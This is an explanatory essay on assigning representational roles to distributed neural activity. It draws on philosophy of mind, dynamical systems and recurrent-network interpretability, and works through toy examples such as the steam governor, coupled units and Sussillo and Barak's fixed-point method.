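# Assigning representational roles to parts of distributed neural activity, and whether interpretability depends on it

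## What it means to give an internal state a representational role

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of large numbers of simple units that affect one another. In most of these systems, a single unit responds to many different things, and any one thing activates many units. Researchers still explain these systems by saying that some part of the activity stands for something, such as one pattern for a face and another for the direction of travel. Saying this gives the part a representational role, which means that it carries information about something and that the rest of the system uses that information to guide what it does. Such claims are used in neuroscience and in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. When activity spreads over thousands of units, these claims raise the questions of what counts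 as a part and what evidence would show that a part has such a role.

### Units, activations and directions

A unit in an artificial network holds a number. To compute it, the network multiplies the number of each unit that feeds into this one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Designers usually arrange the units in layers, each feeding the next. In a recurrent network some connections also loop back, as many do in brains, so a unit's number at one moment affects the same unit later.

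For a given input, a layer of 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 numbers, called its activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, one for each unit. A direction in that space is also a list of 1,000 numbers, which specify how much of each unit to include in a mixture. How far an activation lies along a direction of length one is given by their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Directions are natural candidates for roles because a unit in the next layer computes the same kind of sum with its incoming weights, so the network can pick out a direction in a single step.

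The language models behind current chatbots are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small block of ordinary units works on each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list rather than replacing it. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

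Representational roles looked easier to assign under an older picture of cognition, which Clark (1998) describes in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*. In that picture, the thought that John loves Mary is a string of inner symbols, with separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, each with one role. A network can work in a similar way if it uses one unit for each thing it represents, and its representations are then called local. In a distributed representation, many units together represent one thing, and each unit also takes part in other representations. Clark notes that this overlap helps networks generalise to new cases without extra machinery and keep working after damage. But it also leaves the analyst without ready-made parts to assign roles to.

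### Vehicle, content and use

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" sometimes for a unit or a direction in activation space, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. A report that a language model has a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" could therefore mean that something inside the model responds to mentions of the bridge, or that the bridge is one of the things the model distinguishes. Philosophers call the internal state or process that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Vehicles act on one another and eventually produce the output, while their content makes sense of why they interact as they do. It is clearer to use "feature" for a candidate vehicle and to call the property it tracks its content.

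Questions about contents and questions about vehicles need different evidence. For a language model, the first kind includes whether it represents causal facts about the world or only the grammar and statistics of words, and the second includes whether it represents them in single units or in directions that cut across units. Researchers can make progress on one kind without settling the other. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have located neural activity in the frog that supports catching prey, but still disagree about exactly what that activity represents.

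To be a vehicle, an internal state must carry information about its content, which means that the two vary together reliably. This condition is very easy to meet. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Machine-learning researchers often require nothing more and call any activation a representation of the input, which is harmless for many purposes. Baker and colleagues don't rank this looser usage below the stricter ones, because different projects need the word to mean different things.

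But information alone is not enough to explain what a system does. The format of the information also matters. The signals leaving the eye already contain the information that a cat is in view, but a weighted sum could not recover it, so later stages of the visual system have to rework it. A state may also carry relevant information in a convenient format and still have no effect on what the system does. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Some brain area represents how ripe the apple is, and its activity spills over into a neighbouring area. A scientist recording from the neighbouring area could predict both the ripeness and the choice, even though that area has no part in the decision.

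An internal state is usually said to represent something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. Use is causal, so the most direct evidence for it comes from changing the state and observing the effects downstream. For example, stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in a monkey can shift its judgement of which way dots are moving. The same caution applies to language models. Information may be decodable from a model's internal state without the model using it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns.

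Once a state has a function, it can also fail to perform it. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that a brain area responds to these outlets exactly as it does to faces. By the information standard alone, the area accurately represents "face or face-like outlet", so there is no error. But if the area's function is to help find other people, its response to an outlet is an error.

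### Weak and strong stand-ins

Clark treats it as an empirical hypothesis that people have inner representations, meaning "distinct, identifiable inner resources" that stand in for particular things. People clearly represent the world, since they think about absent friends and next year's holiday, but they might do so without such resources.

He distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense in which an internal state can stand in for something. A state stands in weakly if it carries information about something and helps to control behaviour. His example is a population of neurons in the rat's posterior parietal cortex. It carries information about which way the rat's head is facing, and the rat uses that information to run a maze. He argues that even this modest description is useful, because it identifies the population's purpose and lets researchers ask which other populations draw on it.

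A strong stand-in must also be able to guide appropriate behaviour when its target is absent or doesn't exist. The rat's neurons might not meet this condition, because they could track the head closely as it turns without helping the animal rehearse a turn it isn't making.

Reaching for an object shows how a strong stand-in might arise. Signals about the arm's position take roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds to become usable, yet people correct a reach within the first 70 milliseconds. One explanation is a circuit that takes a copy of the motor command and predicts the feedback before it arrives. Clark also adopts the conjecture that this circuit can run while the arm stays still, producing the imagery people use to practise a movement in their heads. As suggestive evidence, he cites findings that mental rehearsal improves sporting skill and that the cerebellum, a motor area, is active during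 imagery. If the conjecture holds, the same circuit helps with real movements and stands in for movements that are not happening.

### Two units and two diagonals

A made-up network shows how a direction can have a role when no single unit does. Its layer has two units, and its inputs are coloured shapes: red or blue, square or circle, with all four combinations equally common. Score red as +1 and blue as −1, square as +1 and circle as −1. Suppose that after training unit 1 holds colour plus shape, and unit 2 holds colour minus shape. (A negative number here means activity below the resting level.)

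| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Blue square | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Neither unit tracks colour or shape on its own. When unit 1 is at 0, the input could be a red circle or a blue square. But in a plot of the four activation vectors, colour varies along one diagonal and shape along the other. The sum of the two units, which is the dot product with the direction (1, 1), therefore gives the colour whatever the shape, and their difference, the dot product with (1, −1), gives the shape whatever the colour.

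Pohl and colleagues quantify this using the mutual information between a property *s* and a response *r*, written I(s;r), which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing I(s;r) by the total uncertainty about the property, H(s), gives the *sensitivity* of the response. Dividing it by the total variability of the response, H(r), gives the response's *specificity*. In the example, colour has 1 bit of uncertainty, unit 1 has 1.5 bits of variability, and their mutual information is 0.5 bits. Unit 1 therefore has a sensitivity to colour of 0.5 and a specificity of one third, and it scores the same for shape. The sum of the units scores 1 on both measures for colour and 0 on both for shape. Unit 1 has a specificity of 1 for colour and shape taken together, which fits the general point that a response sensitive to several features is specific only to their combination.

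All of that concerns information, but a representational role also requires that the network use the information. Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights of 1 and 1, so that it responds to colour. If its output then determines which bin the object goes into, the colour direction has a role. Now suppose instead that the only downstream unit receives input from unit 1 alone and switches on when unit 1 exceeds 1, which happens only for red squares. An outside observer could still work out the colour from the sum without error, but nothing in the network responds to colour as such. Baker and colleagues mention a similar worry about brains. Neurons connect to relatively few others, so a code that runs along diagonals may be less usable than one that lines up with single neurons, even though both contain the same information.

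Setting unit 1 to zero also disrupts both colour and shape, because red squares become indistinguishable from blue circles. This example is an easy case, since two properties fit at right angles in two dimensions. Many interpretability researchers suspect that real models store more features than they have units by using overlapping directions, which they call superposition.

### What researchers call a representation

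It would help if scientists already agreed on a standard. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey that 736 people completed, and analyses the answers of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them. Respondents read four short accounts of experiments in which brain activity accompanied pictures of faces. They then rated six descriptions of that activity on a seven-point scale, including that it represented the faces, carried information about them, or simply responded to them.

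A very large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether a particular response represented its stimulus, neuroscientists and psychologists on average answered "neither agree nor disagree", and their answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two camps. Both groups were more comfortable saying that the brain responded to the faces or carried information about them. It made little difference whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole area. Describing the area as part of a larger face-recognition network had no detectable effect on whether people said "represents", though it should matter to anyone who thinks a representation must be used. Psychologists agreed more readily when the area responded only to faces. Both groups were unwilling to call it a misrepresentation when a face area responded once to a house.

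Favela and Machery conclude that the concept may be imprecise. This seems plausible, but the survey can't quite establish it, because a scientist with a strict standard of use might also have declined to commit. The scenarios offered correlations and a description of the wider network, but no experiment that altered the activity. Either way, readers can't tell from the word "representation" in a paper which standard its authors had in mind.

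Richmond, in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation for?*, thinks philosophers should stop looking for a special property that the word "representation" refers to. Engineers describe the voltages in a circuit as 1s and 0s so they can use a logical model to understand how the circuit works. The model is useful whether or not the circuit really represents numbers. On his account, neuroscientists do something similar when they say that certain cells represent places. But even if he is right, someone still has to identify the parts, because a model of this sort is accurate only if its elements correspond to causally relevant parts of the system.

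Doubts about representational roles often conflate claims that need separate arguments. One claim is that a given network has no parts with their own roles, perhaps because reciprocal influence (continuous two-way causation between the parts) ties them too closely together. Another is that such parts exist but nobody can find them. Clark considers this a serious possibility because the vehicles of representation may be too complicated in space and time to isolate, and he leaves the question to future tools. Conversely, a method could return a tidy set of parts that nothing downstream in the network uses. A third claim is that interpretability can do without parts that have roles. This may be true when the goal is to warn that a model is about to fail, but false when the goal is to explain how it arrived at an answer.

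## Deciding whether reciprocal influence rules out a division into parts

The idea that reciprocal influence leaves a system without parts that have roles of their own comes from a debate in the 1990s. Some philosophers explained the mind as a kind of computer. Others preferred dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change together over time, and some of them doubted that minds need inner representations at all. Their objection has three premises:

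1. Brains, bodies and their surroundings influence one another continuously and in both directions.
2. To give a part a representational role, an analyst must be able to say what that part contributes to the system's behaviour.
3. Where influence is continuous and runs both ways, the behaviour belongs to the whole, and no part makes a contribution of its own.

If all three claims are true, such systems have no parts that stand for anything. Few people deny that the influence exists, so the argument depends mostly on whether that influence leaves the parts without contributions of their own.

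### The steam engine governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder based the objection on the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing up and outwards as it turns faster. A linkage closes the steam valve as the arms rise and opens it as they fall. When the engine speeds up, it therefore gets less steam and slows down again.

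Van Gelder describes the arms with this equation, in which θ is their angle from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The middle term is the inward effect of gravity, g, on an arm of length l. The last term is friction at the hinges, of strength r, which opposes any movement and lets the arms come to rest.

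At a constant speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which happens when cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). If the arms were half a metre long, for example, the angle would be about 38 degrees with the spindle turning at 5 radians a second, and about 57 degrees at 6. Each steady speed has its own angle, but after a sudden change of speed the arms take time to move, so for a while the angle doesn't match the new speed.

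The speed also changes, at a rate that depends on the valve's opening, which depends on the angle θ. So the speed and the angle each appear in the equation for the other.

Van Gelder rejects the tempting view that the angle represents the speed, partly because standard explanations of the governor never use the concept of representation. This suggests to him that the concept adds nothing to the explanation. He also thinks representation is too simple a relation to describe two quantities that determine each other at every moment.

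Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the standard explanation relies on a representation without using the word. He divides the governor into three components that work on different physical principles. Steam pressure and the engine's load determine how fast the flywheel turns, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The valve responds to the angle of the arms, and the governor keeps the engine's speed steady only because the angle carries information about that speed. For Bechtel, a state stands in for something when another process uses it for the information it carries, as the valve uses the angle. The angle can also misrepresent the speed, since if rust held the arms too low, the valve would let in too much steam.

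Bechtel's reply seems right but limited. The angle meets the standard of information plus use, but someone who already has the equations may learn little from calling it a representation. There is also reason to doubt the third premise. Van Gelder himself introduces the arm equation by imagining the arms disconnected from the valve, so that the speed can stay fixed. The arms make their own contribution, because they turn speed into angle in the same way whether or not the loop is closed.

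### Radios, neurons and tugs of war

Clark offered harder cases in his 1997 book *Being There*, which Shores summarises and quotes in *Continuous Reciprocal Causation*. In one, a radio's sound continuously alters the transmitter sending it the signal. Shores pictures a record player near the radio, with the radio's low notes shaking the needle. Depending on the details, such a loop might run out of control or settle into a balance. Although there are clearly two devices, Clark thinks it would be arbitrary to explain the radio's behaviour by drawing a boundary around it and treating whatever crosses it as input or output. He would accept this approach if the radio received a signal, then broadcast, then received again, because an analyst could follow the exchange turn by turn.

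Clark's other case, which he credits to the roboticist Randall Beer, involves two neurons. Neither tends to oscillate alone, but when they signal to each other continuously, their activity rises and falls in a rhythm. Clark suggests calling one neuron "the brain" and the other "the environment", and asks how that would help anyone understand the rhythm.

Two made-up equations show how much of this is right. Let x and y be the activity of the neurons above or below rest, and suppose that each would fade on its own at a rate of 0.1:

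dx/dt = −0.1x − ay

dy/dt = −0.1y + bx

If a and b are both positive, the pair oscillates at √(ab) radians per unit of time, and the swings slowly die away. If either is zero, there is no oscillation. Asking how much of the rhythm comes from x is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But an analyst can still say exactly what each connection does. For example, making a four times stronger doubles the frequency. The third premise confuses dividing credit for the behaviour among the parts with saying what difference each part makes. An analyst may still be able to do the latter even if mutual influence prevents the former, as it may.

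Clark accepts that a brain network can contain representations even if it is often caught up in reciprocal influence. His example is an imagined network that is closely coupled to some outside process and fires at a particular frequency when that process is present. Other networks use the frequency as a sign of the process. Sometimes signals from elsewhere in the brain produce the same firing when the process is absent, and the person then imagines taking part in it, for instance by playing in a jazz trio.

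He contrasts this with what he calls "nonrepresentational adaptive equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, the inner processes operate only while coupled to the outside, and no inner state has the function of carrying particular information about the outside. His example is a tug of war, where each team's pull continuously affects the other's, but neither team represents the force on the far end of the rope.

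In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), Michael Wheeler made the more general claim that the more reciprocal influence a system contains, the harder it becomes to identify parts with distinct and robust roles, or to explain the system's behaviour by the properties of a few subsystems. Zednik quotes and disputes this claim in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011). Wheeler's claim applies to any system, including one entirely inside the skull. It is a claim about degree, so it doesn't imply that every feedback loop rules out a division into parts.

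Wheeler still thinks that representations will feature in many explanations of intelligent behaviour. Welchman (2008), in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, a review of Wheeler's book, explains that for Wheeler a system can have inner representations if it breaks down into a hierarchy of subsystems that pass information to one another. Whether evolved brains are like this is an empirical matter, and Welchman is less confident than Wheeler that they are. He points to work by Adrian Thompson, who used an evolutionary process to design a circuit on a silicon chip that was already divided into communicating units. The resulting design bypassed those units and exploited physical properties of the chip that remained unknown. One chip is weak evidence about brains, but it shows that a search that rewards only performance may ignore divisions that an analyst would find convenient. Training a neural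 network is roughly this kind of search.

### When the target is absent

Clark's main reply to van Gelder is that the governor and similar examples leave out the cases that made people believe in inner representations. In van Gelder's examples, the thing that the inner state supposedly represents is present and continuously drives the behaviour. But people can also plan next year's holiday, do arithmetic in their heads, or count the windows of a house they used to live in. Nothing in their surroundings guides the count, so something inside them must take the place of the house. These activities require strong stand-ins, which are inner states that can guide behaviour when what they represent is absent.

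A defender of van Gelder could answer that such activities are a small part of intelligent behaviour, most of which is skilled coping with things that are present. Clark agrees that coping came first, both in evolution and in child development. But he denies that this makes thinking about absent things marginal, since that ability may have grown out of coping.

His example is the predictive circuit for reaching, which would explain how people correct a reach before they can use feedback from the arm. Experimenters estimated the delay in this feedback by disrupting the position signals with vibrators strapped to people's tendons and timing how long the arm's motion took to change. A hand moving at one metre a second would travel 20 to 50 centimetres before feedback could affect its motion, yet the corrections come within the first 7 centimetres. Engineers use the same kind of circuit, called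 an emulator, in chemical plants, where measurements also arrive too late.

If the emulator for reaching also produces the imagery of movements, then the same circuit is sometimes tightly coupled to the moving arm and sometimes runs without it. This would be a counterexample to the idea that a part can't have a representational role if it is involved in reciprocal influence. The dual use is only a conjecture, but the general argument doesn't depend on it, because people can think about absent things whatever circuit they use.

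### Coupling inside the network

The reply from absent targets shows that a person can uncouple from the world and go on thinking, but the parts of the brain stay coupled to one another. While someone counts remembered windows, many brain areas are still exchanging signals in both directions. The whole brain state may stand in for the house without any smaller part of it standing in for a particular window. Both neurons in Clark's two-neuron example could be inside the head, and the fact that people can think about absent houses wouldn't help to separate them.

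Clark recognises this as a different worry and grants that his argument doesn't settle it. Recurrent connections can change what information a population of neurons processes, and the same population may have different roles in different contexts. The grouping of neurons may also change. He mentions that a chemical released in the brain might temporarily fuse two networks so that they behave as one. He considers this an empirical question and makes no firm prediction.

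The same worry applies to interpretability. If there is an obstacle, it is influence among the parts of the network. Coupling with the world is seldom a problem, because an analyst studying a trained network usually controls its inputs completely and can hold them fixed.

### Measuring how separable the parts are

Wheeler's claim is about degree, so a way of measuring how separable a system's parts are would help. Simon (1962) described one in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends on their overall condition but not their internal details.

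He illustrated this with a perfectly insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, several hours later the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

In a made-up version, rooms A and B have two cubicles each. The table gives the coupling between each pair of cubicles, which is the rate at which one warms or cools the other per degree of temperature difference.

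| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1.0 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1.0 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | – |

The large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, which is the sign of a nearly decomposable system. With these values, the difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per unit of time, and the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of 0.04, about fifty times more slowly. Starting from 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, the temperatures develop as follows:

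| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Someone who ignored room B would predict about 25 degrees for both A cubicles at time 2, which is less than one degree too high. By time 100, the same prediction would be off by almost 10 degrees. Room B then matters a great deal, but only through its average temperature, so an analyst needs just one thermometer per room. If the couplings between the rooms were also 1.0, both kinds of difference would shrink at a rate of 4, and there would be no period in which the rooms behaved separately.

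This suggests a practical test for a network. A researcher estimates how strongly each part affects every other part, looks for a way to group the parts so that the strong couplings fall within groups, and checks whether the process of interest finishes before the weak couplings between groups have much effect. The same grouping may pass for a quick process, such as recognising a face, but fail for a slow one.

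The result depends on what the researcher takes the parts to be. Suppose that two units obey these made-up equations:

dx/dt = −2x + y

dy/dt = x − 2y

Each unit's effect on the other is half as strong as its effect on itself, so a table of couplings between units would show no separation. But adding the equations shows that the sum x + y decays at a rate of 1 regardless of the difference, and subtracting them shows that the difference x − y decays at a rate of 3 regardless of the sum. Strong reciprocal influence between units is therefore compatible with a perfect division of their activity into directions that don't influence each other.

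In the oscillating neurons, by contrast, no single direction evolves on its own, because the future of any mixture of x and y also depends on some other mixture. The smallest separable part is therefore the pair. The pair, or its rhythm, may still have a role within some larger system.

Linear equations like these can almost always be separated into single directions and oscillating pairs, but brains and trained networks aren't linear. A unit with a threshold may pass on nothing at one moment and a lot the next, so the couplings change with the activity, and a grouping that works for one input may fail for another. Even a very weak coupling can decide the outcome if the system is close to a tipping point. Passing the test also shows only that the system can be divided into those parts. Whether any of them has a representational role still depends on what information it carries and whether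 the rest of the system uses it.

### A mechanism made of coupled parts

Zednik argues that researchers have already explained a system with strong reciprocal influence by dividing it into parts, and that they did so with the mathematics that van Gelder's side had offered as an alternative. Not all dynamical explanations work this way. When people wag both index fingers slowly, they can keep them moving either as mirror images or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. At high speed only the mirror-image pattern survives. A well-known model by Haken, Kelso and Bunz captures this with one equation for φ, the difference in timing between the fingers:

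dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The parallel pattern is stable only while b/a is above 0.25, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The model also predicts that fingers which have switched to the mirror-image pattern won't switch back when they slow down. It makes these predictions without referring to muscles or neurons. Zednik worries that such models describe a regularity without showing why it holds or when it would break down.

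Beer's simulated agent is Zednik's main example of the other kind. The agent has 14 neurons, can move left and right, and must catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It acquired this ability through artificial evolution, along with an undesigned habit of moving back and forth beneath the object several times before settling on a response. Sixteen equations describe the whole system, 14 for the neurons and 2 for the positions of the agent and the object. The neurons' activity determines how the agent moves, and the movement immediately changes their input.

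To analyse this loop, Beer split it into the embodied brain and the environment. For every position of the object relative to the agent, he worked out the velocity at which the agent would eventually settle if its sensory input stayed fixed. The resulting map has regions where the agent would head towards the object and others where it would head away. He then drew the agent's actual paths on the map. When a path enters a region that favours the opposite direction, the agent turns round if it stays there long enough for the neurons to respond. Otherwise it overshoots. The scanning habit is a series of these turns and overshoots.

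Zednik adopts the philosopher Carl Craver's standard that a good description of a mechanism should tell people how to change what the mechanism does. Beer's analysis meets this standard. Shrinking the central region of the map makes the agent avoid objects more often, and enlarging it makes the agent catch them more often. The brain and the environment continuously influence each other, but Beer could still describe and alter the contribution of each.

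Beer also looked inside the agent, making separate maps for four of the neurons between its sensors and its motor neurons. The sum of these maps is close to the map for the whole brain. A fifth neuron in the same layer seemed to play no significant part. The match is only approximate because the motor neurons don't simply add up their inputs, but the analysis still divides a recurrent network into contributions from its parts, which Wheeler expected to become difficult.

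The example is very small, and Zednik accepts that it is an open question whether Beer's methods will work for larger and more realistic systems. Beer could draw his maps because two numbers, the relative positions of agent and object, fix everything the agent senses during a trial. In a brain or a large trained network, researchers would first have to find a small set of quantities that the activity depends on, and these may be patterns that unfold over time.

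## Assigning roles to patterns of activity over time

Recurrent connections might tie neurons together so closely that no part of their activity has a role of its own. Clark replies that this worry may come from looking for the wrong kind of part. A vehicle could be a dynamical pattern, meaning some feature of how activity changes over time, rather than a simple inner state such as a certain set of neurons being active. Such a pattern might form in one context and then disappear. Clark accepts that something must last for anyone to act on a memory, but he thinks lasting states may be only a small share of the possible vehicles.

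On this view, the mathematics that van Gelder's side had offered as an alternative to representations might help researchers find them. Van Gelder himself allowed for this. Clark quotes him as writing that the dynamical approach creates opportunities for "dramatically reconceiving the nature of representation in cognitive systems", and notes that van Gelder claimed only that there might be no inner representations. Chemero (2001), also on that side, objects in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations* to a proposal to extend the concept of representation to cover dynamical theories, because many of the scientists who hold those theories reject representations outright. But their rejection of representations doesn't affect what researchers can find using the mathematics.

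### A memory shared by two units

A made-up pair of units shows how reciprocal influence can produce a pattern with a use. Let x and y be the activity of the units, u and v their inputs, and w the strength of the connection in each direction:

dx/dt = −x + wy + u

dy/dt = −y + wx + v

As in the earlier example of separable directions, the sum and the difference evolve independently:

d(x + y)/dt = −(1 − w)(x + y) + (u + v)

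d(x − y)/dt = −(1 + w)(x − y) + (u − v)

Without input, the sum decays at a rate of 1 − w and the difference at a rate of 1 + w. The time constant, 1 divided by the rate, is the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. If w is 0.9, the time constant is 10 for the sum and about 0.53 for the difference.

Suppose a brief pulse of input raises x to 1 at time 0. The last column shows what would happen to x if the units were disconnected.

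| Time | x | y | Sum | Difference | x if disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sum works as a fading memory of the total input. If the pulse had gone to y instead, the pair would be in almost the same state by time 2, so the network's activity soon reflects how much input arrived but not which unit received it. A pulse of 1 to one unit and −1 to the other would leave no lasting trace.

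Once the difference has faded, each unit holds half the sum, and an observer could read the memory from either one. But neither unit could keep the memory by itself, because it lasts only if each unit keeps replacing some of the activity that the other loses. In this network, reciprocal influence creates the candidate vehicle. For the sum to represent the total input, some later part of the network would also have to use it, for example a third unit that adds x and y and triggers a response when the total is high enough.

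### Connections that are too strong or unequal

This memory depends heavily on w. Raising w from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the sum's time constant from 10 to 100. At exactly 1 the sum never decays, and above 1 it grows without limit.

The activity of real units can't grow without limit, because their responses level off. Suppose each unit receives tanh(wy) or tanh(wx) from the other instead of wy or wx, where tanh is a function that flattens out at +1 and −1. With w at 1.5, the pair has two stable states, with both units at about 0.86 or both at about −0.86. Without further input, the pair settles into the first state if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative. It can then store a single yes-or-no fact indefinitely, but not the size of the input. The sum and the difference also no longer evolve independently, because the effect of a small change in one unit depends on how active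 that unit already is.

States that sustain themselves in this way are central to *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind* (Schöner, 2019). Schöner considers populations in which each neuron responds most strongly to a certain value of some feature, such as a place in the visual field. Neurons tuned to similar values excite one another, and neurons tuned to different values inhibit one another. When input at one place becomes strong enough, the resting state becomes unstable and a peak of activity forms there. The peak persists if the input then weakens. If the connections are strong enough, it persists even after the input stops, which is how Schöner models working memory. He takes these stable peaks to be the representations on which thought and behaviour are based, and holds that decisions occur when one stable state replaces another.

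Schöner compares such a population to a laser, in which about 10²² atoms emit light in step with a single standing wave. The wave changes more slowly than the atoms, so physicists can predict the light's behaviour from the wave's size without following each atom. Similarly, single neurons change within milliseconds, while population states last from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. If the population state controls its neurons, it is reasonable to assign the representational role to that state. However, this is a research programme supported by models, and Schöner acknowledges that brain processes may cross timescales in ways that invalidate the comparison.

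When the connections are unequal, the network can store an input along a different direction from the one that determines how much the input counts. Suppose that, in the original equations, the connection from y to x has a strength of 8.1 and the connection from x to y has a strength of 0.1. The time constants are still 10 and 0.53, but the slow quantity is now x + 9y, so a pulse to y counts nine times as much as a pulse to x. Yet after the fast part has faded, x is nine times as active as y.

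Activity can also grow before it fades. A pulse that raises y to 1 drives x up to about 3.6 before both decay. Mathematicians call such systems non-normal. An analyst who looked only for the most active direction would find where the memory is stored but could be badly wrong about which inputs affect it.

### Searching a trained network for slow patterns

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which combinations of units to add or subtract. The search usually starts from the activity's trajectory, which is its path through activation space. At a fixed point, activity does not change. A fixed point is an attractor if activity returns to it after any small push, and a saddle if activity returns after pushes in some directions but moves farther away after pushes in others. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. Activity returns to the line if pushed off it, but stays where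 it ends up if pushed along it. When w is exactly 1, all the two units' states in which x equals y form a line attractor. A manifold is a smooth curve, sheet or higher-dimensional surface within the larger space, so a line attractor is a one-dimensional manifold.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, gave a procedure for finding these structures. If F(x) is the rate of change of the network's activity in state x, they define

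q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the activity. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on its task and pick many states from its trajectories. From each, adjust the state (but not the weights) until q is as small as possible. If q reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. If q is only very small, it is a slow point.
2. Near each of these points, approximate the network by linear equations like those for the two units. The strengths in these equations depend on the weights and on how sensitive each unit is in that state.
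3. Find the directions that evolve independently in the linear equations, and how fast activity grows or shrinks along each. Directions with rates near zero may hold memories.

Slow points matter because a trained network may not need a perfect memory. *Opening the Black Box* includes an example with two variables and no fixed point, in which activity still passes slowly through a narrow region. The linear equations there match those of the two units with w equal to 1, plus a slow drift. Looking only for exact fixed points would miss this region.

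Sussillo and Barak tried the procedure on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to stay at +1 or −1 according to the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of outputs. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. When Sussillo and Barak increased the size of a pulse in small steps, the activity came closer to a saddle each time before falling back, until a pulse was large enough to send it to another attractor. This arrangement of fixed points emerged from training, which had specified only the correct outputs.

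The vehicle can be a pattern of movement in the activity rather than a state where it comes to rest. A second network, with 200 units, produced a wave at any of 51 frequencies depending on its input. For each frequency, the activity went round a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The activity never came near this point, but linear equations approximating the network's behavior there still predicted the frequency closely. The frequency corresponds to how the activity circulates, which a snapshot wouldn't show directly.

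A third network had to output the average of the last two input pulses, and so had to remember two numbers. This network of 100 units had an almost flat sheet of slow points with two slow directions. To test whether the linear descriptions were good enough, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the one for the nearest slow point. The linear systems closely reproduced how the network stored a new pulse, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but the error was eleven times larger for how it moved the previous pulse into its new place.

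Such tests are important because the theory behind the procedure doesn't fully cover memories. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a hyperbolic fixed point. At such a point, activity grows or shrinks at a definite rate in every direction. A perfect memory needs a direction in which activity does neither, so the theorem doesn't apply.

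The sensitivity to w also raises the question of whether a line attractor could survive in a brain, where connections keep changing. When Sussillo and Barak added a little random noise to the weights of their third network, its memories drifted faster, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the average error remained below 0.01. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) offers an explanation. If, everywhere on the sheet, activity returns to the sheet much faster than it drifts along it, a small change in the weights leaves a similar sheet nearby. The memory is no longer perfect, but it may last long enough for the task.

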